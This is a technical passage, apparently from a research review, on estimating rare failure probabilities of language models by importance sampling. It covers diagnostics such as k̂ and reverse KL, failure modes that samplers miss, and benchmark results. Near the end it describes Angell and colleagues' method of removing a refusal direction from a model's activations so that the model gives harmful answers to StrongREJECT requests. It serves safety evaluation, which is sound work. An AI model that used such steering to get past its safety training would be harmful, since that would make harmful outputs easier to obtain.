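They found that at 0.7 the squared error of the smoothed estimate falls roughly as n^(−0.6), so halving the root-mean-square error takes about ten times as many samples instead of the usual four times. A later version of the method lowers the threshold for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) sets the threshold at the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀ n, which is 0.67 for 1,000 samples and 0.5 for 100.

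A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so the weights cannot have infinite variance. The index is still useful, however. *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a guide to software for the method, explains that weights with finite variance can behave at a given sample size as if their variance were infinite.

This makes k̂ the best of these diagnostics for gradual mismatch. Suppose again that the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of about 500 failure weights then give a k̂ of roughly 0.3 for 100-token failures and well above 1 for 1,000-token failures. The second value clearly indicates that the sample lacks the weights that determine the mean.

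A separate mode gives no such warning. The A failures have weights of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the B failures have weights of 80, with no values in between to inform the fit. If the A weights varied uniformly by up to 25% in either direction, k̂ for the failures would be well below zero in a run without B failures, which suggests a tail with an upper limit. One B failure would raise k̂ to about 1. Simulations by Vehtari and colleagues also show that k̂ depends strongly on which values are sampled. With 100 draws, three different pairs of distributions had k̂ values between 0.64 and 0.66. With more draws, the values were 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28.

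For rare failures, it also matters which weights go into the fit. Vehtari and colleagues recommend calculating k̂ for the specific quantity h being averaged, and they multiply each weight by √(1 + h²) when h can be zero. For a failure indicator, this multiplies failure weights by 1.41 and leaves harmless weights unchanged. In the example, the largest values would still all come from harmless outputs, so k̂ would provide no information about the failures. Fitting the tail to the failures alone avoids this. Self-normalised estimates are ratios, and *The role of tail dependence in estimating posterior expectations* finds that k̂ can be unreliable for them, even when calculated separately for numerator and denominator.

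### Measuring the mismatch from the proposal's samples

An evaluator might also try to estimate χ² directly. Yang and colleagues tested this in a constructed example with a few discrete outputs. Their proposal concentrated on one side of the failure event and gave too little probability to the other. They drew repeated batches from it and estimated both χ² and the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the proposal's failures and the target's. Most batches missed the under-covered side, so the χ² estimates fell far below the exact value, whereas the reverse KL estimates clustered around the exact reverse KL.

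The largest terms in χ² come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever produces, so the estimate is least reliable where coverage is worst. Reverse KL instead averages log(q′/p′) over the proposal's failures, so it depends mainly on outputs that the proposal produces often. Here p′ and q′ are again the target's and the proposal's distributions within the failure event.

Reverse KL is stable, but it is insensitive to failure probability that the proposal misses. In the two-mode example it is 1.6, almost all of it from mode A. If q(B) fell from one in a million to zero, χ² would become infinite, but reverse KL would stay at 1.6. A proposal that omits a fraction s of the target's failure probability and matches the rest has a reverse KL of −ln(1 − s), which is only 0.7 when half of the failure probability is omitted.

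In practice the evaluator cannot measure even this value within the failure event, because calculating p′ = p/μ requires the true μ, which is known in a constructed example but not in an evaluation. If the evaluator substitutes the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ from a run without B, p′ and q′ agree on every sampled failure, and the calculated reverse KL is zero.

Yang and colleagues use the reverse KL over all outputs as their training penalty, which doesn't involve μ. In the example it is 4.7, compared with 3.9 for a proposal that fails equally often but keeps the target's proportions. However, the evaluator needs μ to work out that 3.9 is the right figure for comparison. Yang and colleagues say that the penalty does not guarantee coverage and cannot recover modes that the training signal systematically misses. In an example from Xu, samplers trained by minimising a reverse KL divergence reached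 only two of eight components and missed 78–87% of the probability, yet their effective sample size ratios were between 0.91 and 0.97.

### Repeating the run with more samples

Another common precaution is to increase n and see whether the estimate changes. With gradual mismatch it often does, because the large weights begin to appear. Splitting a large sample into batches gives a similar check. If the median batch estimate is well below the estimate from the whole sample, the whole-sample estimate depends heavily on a few large weights.

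When the samples miss a failure mode, the estimate can stay constant over a wide range of sample sizes. In the example, 90% of runs with 100,000 samples still miss mode B. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples shrinks the standard error tenfold, so the evaluator usually becomes more confident in the wrong value.

Xu tested a similar procedure, which searches for modes from R random starting points and compares the total probability and the number of modes found with the results from R/4 starts. With R = 32 on one target, both searches found the same four of eight modes and their totals agreed exactly, but the estimate of the missing probability was wrong by 0.29. Both searches can easily miss any mode that a single start reaches with a probability below about 1/R, just as a run and a smaller version of it both miss a failure mode with q well below 1/n. Such a check can still be informative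 when the search is large enough. Xu's full diagnostic passed 16 of 60 configurations, and in 15 of those the error was below 0.01.

Repeated runs of the same size cannot replace a check on coverage. A hundred runs of 1,000 samples are equivalent to one run of 100,000, and nine times out of ten they all give about the same wrong answer. Choosing between proposals by the spread of repeated estimates can favour the one that misses more. Squared error can do the same even when the true value is known, because an underestimate adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while an overestimate can add any amount. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the most severely underestimated event also showed the largest apparent improvement over naive Monte Carlo.

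### Checks that bring in outside information

Xu proves that no method that evaluates a target density at finitely many points, with finite precision, can certify that no probability has been missed. Two targets can give the same results at every evaluated point, even though the missing probability is near 0 for one and near 1 for the other. The proof concerns continuous densities, but the reasoning also applies to text, where a few thousand sampled answers leave almost all possible answers unexamined. An evaluator can still look for evidence that doesn't depend on where the proposal samples.

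A second proposal, built in a different way, can provide evidence of a missed failure mode. Suppose the evaluator trains another model on answers that refuse first and then comply, and this model produces B in 40% of samples and A in one in a million. Almost every run of 1,000 samples then gives an estimate of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, four times the original estimate. The original standard error is far too small to explain the gap, so at least one proposal is missing some of the failures.

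The higher estimate deserves more weight. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and its expectation is at most the true value μ, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds cμ is at most 1/c for any proposal fixed in advance, however bad its coverage. There is no comparable limit on how often an estimate can be too low. If the true value were 2 × 10⁻⁵, a single estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ or more would have a probability of at most 25%, and three independent ones in a row at most 1 in 64. Averaging the two proposals' estimates would give 5 × 10⁻⁵, only half the actual value of 10⁻⁴.

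Agreement between proposals is weaker evidence, because they may all miss the same failure mode. Two copies of the target fine-tuned on the same immediately compliant answers would probably both miss B and agree on an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes the same problem in adaptive methods that use many proposals, where several can collapse onto one region. It introduces an effective number of proposals to measure this redundancy, which the ordinary effective sample size does not detect. Agreement is more informative when the proposals use different training data, different ways of altering the model or different search signals, but they could still all miss the same mode.

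The evaluator can also learn more than the totals show by taking the failures from one proposal and calculating the weights they would have had under the other. B failures from the new proposal would have a weight of 80 under the original one, whereas every failure sampled from the original had a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁵. This difference shows that the original proposal is the faulty one and that it under-covers B failures.

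The same calculation works for known failures of the target, such as those from naive Monte Carlo runs or usage logs, provided that the prompt is the same. The relevant figure is w/n, the amount the failure would have added to the estimate if the proposal had produced it. For a B failure this is 0.08, or 4,000 times the whole original estimate. If the failure came from random sampling of the target, it is also evidence that such failures make up a substantial share of the target's failures. A failure that a red team found by deliberate search is weaker evidence of frequency, because it may belong to a mode with a huge weight but a negligible probability, like the tiny mode that inflated the variance without affecting typical estimates.

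Low weights on all known failures show that the proposal covers those failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it covers a failure mode that produced none of them. Ruling out such a mode takes about as many target samples as finding it. The check also requires that the known failures played no part in building the proposal, because a proposal should cover the examples it was built from. This matters for methods such as that of Angell and colleagues, which build the proposal from examples of the target behaviour.

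When too few real failures are available, the evaluator can plant some, for example by choosing a harmless event that resembles the feared failure and has a known probability under the target. A refusal followed by a particular unusual word could serve. Whoever builds the proposal should not know about the planted event. Yang and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained a proposal to produce the token "connect", then applied it unchanged to events that other tokens could also trigger. The error grew when they added tokens that the training had not targeted.

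If the estimate misses a planted failure mode, the procedure can miss modes of that kind, and it may have missed a real one too. Recovering the planted mode is reassuring only about similar failures. The proposal model may sample a planted word much more easily than a change of course halfway through an answer, and evaluators can plant only the kinds of failure they think of.

Finally, the evaluator can check the same proposal against naive Monte Carlo on a less rare version of the event. If a judge or classifier scores the outputs, the evaluator can lower the threshold until the target fails often enough to count failures directly. Yang and colleagues obtained reference values of this kind by applying a profanity classifier to GPT-2 text at 21 thresholds. For ten-token outputs, the probability of exceeding the threshold fell from 28% at the lowest threshold to about 9 in 100,000 at the highest.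 Ten thousand direct samples would keep the relative error to about 10% or less for probabilities of at least 1%. At the highest threshold, even 512,000 samples left a relative standard error of 15%. Some failures, such as an agent deleting important data, have no natural score. For these, a necessary step, such as issuing any delete command, can serve as the less rare event.

A disagreement at a mild threshold shows that the weights are wrong or that the proposal under-covers part of the milder event, so trusting the estimate for the rarer event would be unwise. Agreement is harder to interpret because the mix of modes can change with severity. Suppose that at a mild threshold the target fails once in 100 answers, nearly always by giving a vague answer straight away. Mode B would make up less than 1% of these failures, so a proposal that missed it entirely would still pass. At a threshold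 where the target fails once in 1,000 answers, missing B would lower the estimate by 8%. Detecting that shortfall takes about a million samples from the target, which would contain about 80 B failures anyway.

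## Experiments in which the true probability is known

The samples themselves may not reveal an underestimate, so testing a method for this error requires a reference probability for the same event, obtained without using the proposal. For moderately rare events, researchers can get one by counting failures. Counting takes too much computation for the rarest events, so researchers have turned to simple events whose probability is easier to calculate, such as the appearance of a particular word.

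### Reference probabilities near one in a billion

The main event that Yang and colleagues test for is a chosen token appearing anywhere in a model's continuation of a fixed prompt. GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) continues "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion) responds to "Tell me a story".

An output can contain many copies of the token but only one first copy. The probability of the event is therefore the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the first copy appears there. To estimate it, one samples ordinary outputs from the target and computes for each of them

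Σ p(v | text before position ℓ),

where v is the chosen token and ℓ runs up to and including the first copy of v, or to the end if v does not appear. If a three-token output gives v probabilities of 1, 3 and 2 in a billion at its three positions, it contributes 6 × 10⁻⁹, even though v never appeared. These contributions average exactly μ, because p(v | text) is the chance that v comes next after that text. The method replaces a random draw that almost always fails with the known probability of its success.

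Every output contributes to the reference for every token in the vocabulary, so one set of 1,024,000 outputs is enough for all tokens at a given length. For the rarest token in 50-token outputs, with μ = 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues report a relative standard error of 0.74%. Matching that precision by counting would take about 4.6 trillion outputs.

These references do not depend on a proposal, but they can still miss part of an event. Suppose that a certain opening occurs once in 100 million outputs and that the token follows it half the time. These outputs alone add 5 × 10⁻⁹ to μ, which is more than the whole reference value just quoted, yet a sample of a million outputs has only a 1% chance of containing the opening. The standard error would not reveal the omission, for the same reason as in importance sampling. The references are most trustworthy for tokens that the model could produce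 almost anywhere with a tiny probability. Agreement with a trained proposal is further evidence that a reference is accurate, since the proposal searches in a different way.

Another ten events require three tokens, either in a given order or in any order. An output contributes to the reference probabilities for these events only at positions where just one of the required tokens is still missing, and the relative standard error reaches 9% even with 512,000 outputs. The remaining 63 events use the profanity classifier described earlier. Their reference probabilities come from counting, and none is rarer than about 6 in 100,000. With the 246 single-token events, there are 319 events in total.

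### Training a proposal before any failure has appeared

The proposal starts as a copy of the target. Yang and colleagues adjust it with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Training takes 300 steps. In each step, the current proposal writes 128 outputs, and the algorithm changes the added weights in the direction that increases the average of

S(y) − λ R(y).

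Yang and colleagues call the score S a surrogate. For a single token v, S is the average of log q(v | text so far) over positions. It increases whenever the proposal gives v more probability, whether or not v appears. Without such a score, the proposal would have nothing to learn from, because at μ = 10⁻⁹ the target would almost certainly produce no failure in the whole training budget of 38,400 outputs.

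R is the reverse Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier, which keeps the proposal close to the target. The algorithm computes it over the full vocabulary at each position and sums the results, so every output also provides information about tokens the proposal could have chosen but did not. The multiplier λ starts at 10 and is then adjusted according to the effective sample size. Once a tenth of the outputs in a batch are failures, λ is adjusted toward an in-event ratio of 0.1. That target is modest, since it allows weights so uneven that 100 failures provide only as much information as ten equally weighted ones.

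The surrogate determines which failures the proposal learns to produce. Its precision is the share of highly scored outputs that are failures, and its recall is the share of failures that it scores highly. Yang and colleagues argue that only recall is essential. Low precision wastes samples on outputs that count as zero, but low recall leaves some failures sampled too rarely, which the penalty cannot correct.

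One of their examples is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards any delete command has high recall because every such failure contains one, though many delete commands are harmless. A surrogate that rewards one particular wording of the command would miss agents that delete the data through a script. In the two-mode example, rewarding compliance in the first sentence would favour mode A and miss mode B entirely. The single-token surrogate does not miss failures in this way, since it rewards the token at every position.

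### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate many times and take the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

With 128 samples per estimate, this error averaged 1.17, or a factor of about 15, for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The next table gives the number of samples needed to reduce the error to 1 for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each row gives the geometric mean over ten events.

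| Model and output length | Samples from the trained proposal | Naive Monte Carlo samples | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 8.73 × 10⁷ | 1,750 times |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 7.73 × 10⁷ | 1,660 times |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 9.24 × 10⁷ | 949 times |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 1.35 × 10⁸ | – |

The naive budgets are close to 3/μ, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The trained proposals needed fewer samples than that for 230 of the 235 single-token events on which Yang and colleagues ran the full method, and at least 1,000 times fewer for 58% of them. The reduction was larger for rarer events and exceeded a factor of a million for GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁸.

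A geometric mean reduces the effect of one very bad event, and there seem to be some such events at 50 tokens. Training takes 1,067 seconds and drawing 1,103 outputs takes about 28 more, but the reported average total is 2,235 seconds. Both averages can be right only if some of the ten events needed hundreds of thousands of samples or more. Nine events at about 320 samples and one at about 70 million would fit, and the last would have gained almost nothing over naive Monte Carlo. When a proposal missed the accuracy target, Yang and colleagues added simulated naive samples, so a failed proposal has a sample budget close to the naive one.

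Training a proposal saves time only when the event is sufficiently rare. For ten-token outputs on GPT-2, training takes as long as drawing about 46,000 naive samples. At the highest profanity threshold, the trained proposal needed 64 samples and naive Monte Carlo needed 34,858, so naive Monte Carlo was faster once training was included. The same was true on Gemma-2.

Most of these results do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Yang and colleagues list five individual estimates for ten-token outputs, covering events with probabilities from 6 × 10⁻⁴ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Three were below the reference value and two were above, all within 36% of it. This looks like ordinary scatter, with no sign of a missed mode, though five estimates cannot rule one out.

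### Proposals that lost part of the event

Other versions of the method failed, usually by concentrating on a few of the ways the event could happen. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal collapsed onto the outputs that the surrogate rewarded most, and the estimates were far too low. When the penalty was too strong, the event stayed so rare that many batches contained no examples of it. The right strength depended on the event and changed during training, so no fixed setting avoided both problems.

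The results also depended on which outputs were used to compute the penalty. Computing it on the target's own outputs did not work, because those almost never include the event and so give no information about distortion within it. Computing it only on failures left the early steps of training with no penalty. A penalty based on the chi-square divergence, which determines the variance, produced in-event weights that spanned many more orders of magnitude than those produced by the reverse Kullback–Leibler penalty.

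Yang and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, a standard way to build proposals, which ranks sampled outputs by score and shifts the proposal towards the best of them. With ten-token outputs, two simple versions needed fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo to reach some accuracy levels, but with 50-token outputs neither gave a measurable gain. More flexible versions, which adjusted LoRA weights, did worse. One of these weighted the best outputs by their importance weights and hardly changed the proposal; two of three test tokens appeared only once each in 64,000 samples. Another omitted the weights and concentrated the proposal on outputs already selected, which led to severe underestimation. The cross-entropy method reinforces tokens sampled from the proposal, whereas the gradient of the surrogate also accounts for tokens that were not sampled.

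The three-token events show most clearly how the number of ways an event can occur affects how much the trained proposal helps. For "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, the proposal needed 1,152 samples and naive Monte Carlo needed 2.4 million, a reduction by a factor of 2,090. When the order did not matter, the proposal needed 4,096 and naive Monte Carlo 805,000, a factor of 196. The factor is smaller partly because the second event is three times as common, so naive Monte Carlo needed fewer samples, and partly because the proposal needed 3.6 times as many to cover six possible orders. Including training lowers the factors to 35 and 11.

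The reference values show how much probability a proposal would miss if it learned only one order of the words. The sequence "the", "was", "connect" accounts for about a third of the probability that all three words appear. The sequence "the", "was", "village" accounts for only 7% of the probability for its three words, so a proposal that learned only that order would typically give an estimate 14 times too low.

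The proposal trained on "connect" became less accurate when other tokens could also trigger the event, which lowers recall. Its error also grew when the event required further tokens in addition to "connect", which lowered precision but left recall perfect. So a surrogate for a necessary step can still be useful, though its estimates are less accurate. The experiment covered five events with one fixed proposal, and Yang and colleagues call it preliminary.

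### How squared error rewards underestimates

The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is the mean of (μ̂/μ − 1)², the squared relative error. Yang and colleagues avoid it because it treats errors in the two directions very differently:

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| 100μ | 9,801 | 2 |
| 10μ | 81 | 1 |
| 0.1μ | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.01μ | 0.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

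The mean squared relative error of naive Monte Carlo is about 1/(nμ), or 78 million for 128 samples and μ = 10⁻¹⁰. Almost all of this error comes from the rare runs that contain a failure. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of 1, so it would appear 78 million times better by this measure.

A milder form of this effect explains why the worst underestimates in the comparison by Yang and colleagues came with the largest apparent improvement. The event was the token "TheNitrome", which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰.

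The measure also depends heavily on whether a test includes a rare overestimate. Suppose someone tests the two-mode proposal with 100 runs of 1,000 samples each. In about nine out of ten such tests, no run contains a B failure, so every estimate is 80% too low and the squared relative error is 0.64, compared with about 10 for naive Monte Carlo. The proposal then looks about 16 times better than naive Monte Carlo, although its true mean squared error is 64 times worse.

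The 95th-percentile log error doesn't have this weakness, but standards based on it can allow large underestimates. An estimate five times too low has a log error of 0.7, so the two-mode proposal would meet the factor-of-ten standard even though it misses four-fifths of the failure probability in nearly every run. A proposal could meet that standard while always missing almost 90%. With a limit of 0.5, the strictest level for which Yang and colleagues plot average savings, it could still miss 68%. The budgets in the earlier table therefore apply to order-of-magnitude estimates and do not guarantee that the proposal has found every important mode.

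### Earlier tests that sampled inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already tested importance sampling against known probabilities, using ARC's random-input setup. The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, random English words and random Spanish tokens. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and usually selected 256 tokens that the model had emitted with a frequency between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then make about 65,000 model calls per token, so few that naive sampling would almost never find even one input that triggers the token.

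Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. The independent-token sampler changes the distribution at each input position separately and favours tokens that, according to the model's gradient, raise the score of the output in question. Because it treats positions separately, it cannot represent combinations of tokens. If the model emits the output only when the last two input tokens match, this sampler can make matches common only by concentrating on one matching pair, so it samples the others too rarely. The random-walk sampler changes one token at a time in a complete input and favours inputs with a high score, so it can capture combinations. Its sampling probabilities are known only up to a constant, which makes its estimate self-normalised, but they found that most of its error had other causes.

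The other two methods need no triggering input. They run ordinary inputs and extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores. The recombination method splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 activations into over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the output. If the parts are dependent, the estimate is biased. The method still performed worse than importance sampling when given many more samples, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption. The Gaussian method is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the output's score and the highest score.

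Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
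| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but its accuracy was modest. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate either 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The independent-token sampler got worse as the models grew, and Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. One input distribution paired letters with words and ended with a letter for the model to complete. For the four-layer model on these inputs, the loss was 0.55 for the random-walk sampler and 2.30 for the independent-token sampler, barely better than the 2.50 from guessing a constant. On Spanish tokens, the independent-token sampler did better, with a loss of 1.66 against 2.19 for the random-walk sampler. The better proposal therefore depended on how the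 model reached the output, which the evaluator doesn't usually know in advance.

Wu and Hilton calculated these losses from transformed estimates, because many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is infinite. They transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss separately for each method and input distribution, and left out the token under test when fitting the values. The transformation corrects any consistent underestimation and replaces every zero with b. The comparison therefore measures how much information an estimate contains for someone who already knows the true probabilities of similar events. An evaluator studying a real failure has no such calibration data and would have to report an estimate of zero unchanged.

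### Scoring the raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and input distributions without this calibration. Their loss remains finite at zero:

μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from μ to μ̂.

The small constant ε keeps the integral finite, and α sets the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive about the same penalty. Higher values penalise underestimates more. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0 gives squared error up to a constant factor.

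At α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu use there, the penalty for a tenfold error in either direction is about 3. The penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion token and about 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 token, because the second error is much larger in relative terms. These penalties depend on ε, but Parulekar and Liu report that the methods ranked the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

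Importance sampling does badly on this measure. For the four-layer model and a distribution of capitalised tokens from Python code, the average loss was 1,167 for the random-walk sampler, 561 for the independent-token sampler and 91 for recombination. Averages in the hundreds must come largely from estimates at or near zero, and Parulekar and Liu confirm that both importance samplers often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens. The constant b in Wu and Hilton's scoring had hidden these failures.

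The ranking changed between the two comparisons because of both the different scoring and a code correction. In the public code for the recombination method, a routine treated satisfied constraints as violated. Parulekar and Liu corrected this error, which improved the method's results. Wu and Hilton had noted minor bugs in the same routine but expected them to have no effect.

Parulekar and Liu add their own method, based on multilevel splitting. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors, keeps the roughly 40% closest to producing the output, copies these with small random changes until there are 2,000 again, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds. The method needs no importance weights, but its random changes follow a fitted distribution of activations that differs from the real one. This causes a true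 bias, to which Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs.

At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination did better. Recombination tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, which helps it under a loss that penalises underestimates. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a danger might accept this bias, but a low loss at α = 2 does not show that the estimates are close to the true probabilities.

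The references in this benchmark are also much less precise than those of Yang and colleagues. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs contain about four hits, so the relative standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu show that this noise is small compared with the differences in error between tokens, though it matters for the rarest ones. The selection of tokens probably adds a distortion too, because a token with a true probability below 10⁻⁹ enters the test only if it came up more often than expected. The lowest references are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, which would make an accurate method seem to underestimate.

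### Single tokens and real misconduct

Wu and Hilton concede that single-token outputs are unrealistic, because a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out. The failures people fear involve long answers or series of actions. The longest outputs in these tests had 50 tokens, and the weights can vary more when outputs are longer.

The tests also make the search for failures unusually easy. For a single token, a formula specifies what to reward at every position and covers the whole event. Yang and colleagues chose such informative surrogates to isolate the problem of training a proposal. Nobody has a surrogate with known recall for deception or sabotage, and low recall causes a proposal to miss failures.

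The outputs are also rare for different reasons. Many of the rarest GPT-2 tokens are odd strings such as "RandomRedditor" and "externalToEVA", which the model is unlikely to produce in any story. Such a token can appear at many positions and after many openings, but raising its score everywhere makes all of these routes more likely at once. A safety-trained model may rarely give harmful answers because training has suppressed them, perhaps more thoroughly on some routes than on others. A change that makes the model comply immediately may not make it more likely to comply after first refusing.

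Wu and Hilton reply that formally defined events can cover more than single words. For example, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its response with "YES". This event is precise, but the shortcut that produced the one-in-a-billion references doesn't work for it, because the target's next-token probabilities don't indicate how close a program came to having a bug, as they do for single words. The reference has to come from counting failures in samples, which is practical only when failures are common enough that importance sampling is hardly needed.

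## Experiments on harmful outputs of safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested their method on failures that are rare but common enough to count. They used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and added no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training). They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five openly available safety-trained models.

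| Model | Requests answered harmfully when the model always picks its most probable token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge is a small language model that StrongREJECT's developers fine-tuned for the benchmark. It is instructed not to treat a legal or ethical disclaimer as a refusal if the answer still contains useful information. An answer that objects first and then helps, like mode B in the two-mode example, can therefore count as a failure.

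### Steering strength and mismatch

The proposal is the target model with its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input text and its next-token probabilities, shifted towards unsafe behaviour. Angell and colleagues compare the target's activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it as the proposal generates text. This takes no training, and a single number sets how much of it is removed. Two further settings bring the proposal closer to the target, one by mixing in the target's token probabilities and the other by letting the target finish the answer.

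A proposal that suppresses refusal can still produce mode B, in which the model refuses and then complies. The shift applies at every token, so it can also make compliance more likely after an opening refusal. But it may not raise the probability of the two modes in the same proportion.

Angell and colleagues found that stronger steering raised the average harm score of the proposal's answers but also increased its mismatch with the target, and with it the variance of the estimates. A rough calculation shows why the best strength can be well short of the maximum. Suppose the target answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, full steering raises this to half the time, and the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line in between. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, observed roughly such a line when they blended a model with a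 less safe version of itself. Suppose also that failures are 200 tokens long, and that the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 at full strength and proportionally less at lower strengths. At strength s, the variance is then lower than that of naive Monte Carlo by a factor of about

(r/μ) / (1 + χ²) = e^(8.5s − 8s²).

At full strength the proposal fails half the time, but the factor is only 1.7. The best strength is about 0.53, where the proposal fails about 1% of the time and the factor is nearly 10. This calculation covers only gradual mismatch, and a mode that the proposal samples too rarely would add to the variance.

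To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues sample answers from randomly chosen steered models and use the harmful ones to estimate each candidate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's failures. They do this on 10% of the requests, about 31, then use one proposal per target model for all the requests. This divergence penalises under-coverage, but because it is estimated from steered models' answers, a failure mode that none of them produces can't influence the choice.

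The published formula also favours requests that fail often. For a single request, the expected value of the quantity they minimise is

μ × (average of −log q(y) over the target's failures).

When the evaluator sums over several requests, a request with a 10% chance of failure counts a thousand times as much as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Unless the code rescales each request's contribution, the frequent failures largely determine which proposal is used for the rare ones.

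Angell and colleagues tested this choice by comparing 500-sample estimates from several steering strengths with the direct counts. The selected proposal had the lowest mean squared error on every model. However, this measure gives even more weight to frequent failures. A 50% error on a failure probability of 10% adds 0.0025 to the sum of squares, whereas an estimate of zero for a one-in-10,000 failure adds 10⁻⁸. The test is good evidence that very strong steering hurts the estimates, but little evidence about which strength is best for the rarest failures.

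### What the agreement with direct counts covers

In the main comparison, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from the selected proposal and compared the weighted estimates with the fraction of harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples. The two were close for most requests. Across their experiments, they report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

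How much this agreement shows depends on how precise the direct counts are:

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Direct estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻² |

Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise, but they print the upper limit for ten harmful answers as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which must be a mistake because it is below the estimate. An estimate five times too low, as in the two-mode example, would lie well outside the interval for a request with ten harmful answers but well inside it for a request with one. Direct counts can therefore check individual requests down to a failure probability of about one in a thousand. Below that, only a consistent pattern across many requests would reveal an underestimate.

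The comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000. Going by the first table, this removes about 44% of all model-request pairs, including 82% of those for Olmo-3-7B. The removed pairs are mostly the rarest failures, for which importance sampling would be most useful.

Leaving them out also causes the same selection effect as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. A request with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ enters the comparison only if its direct estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, so a perfectly accurate weighted estimate will look at least ten times too low. An evaluator who sees this gap can't tell whether the proposal has missed a mode or the direct estimate was too high by chance.

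Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. For requests with that failure probability, the direct count used as a reference averages one harmful answer, and 37% of these requests drop out because they have none. The claim may well be true, but the direct count is too noisy to confirm it for any single request.

The comparison also raises every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that value. The smallest nonzero direct estimate is 10⁻⁴, so this floor affects only the weighted estimates and the naive estimates from smaller samples. It limits the measured error of severe underestimates. If the direct estimate is 10⁻⁴, a weighted estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² counts as two orders of magnitude too low instead of more than seven.

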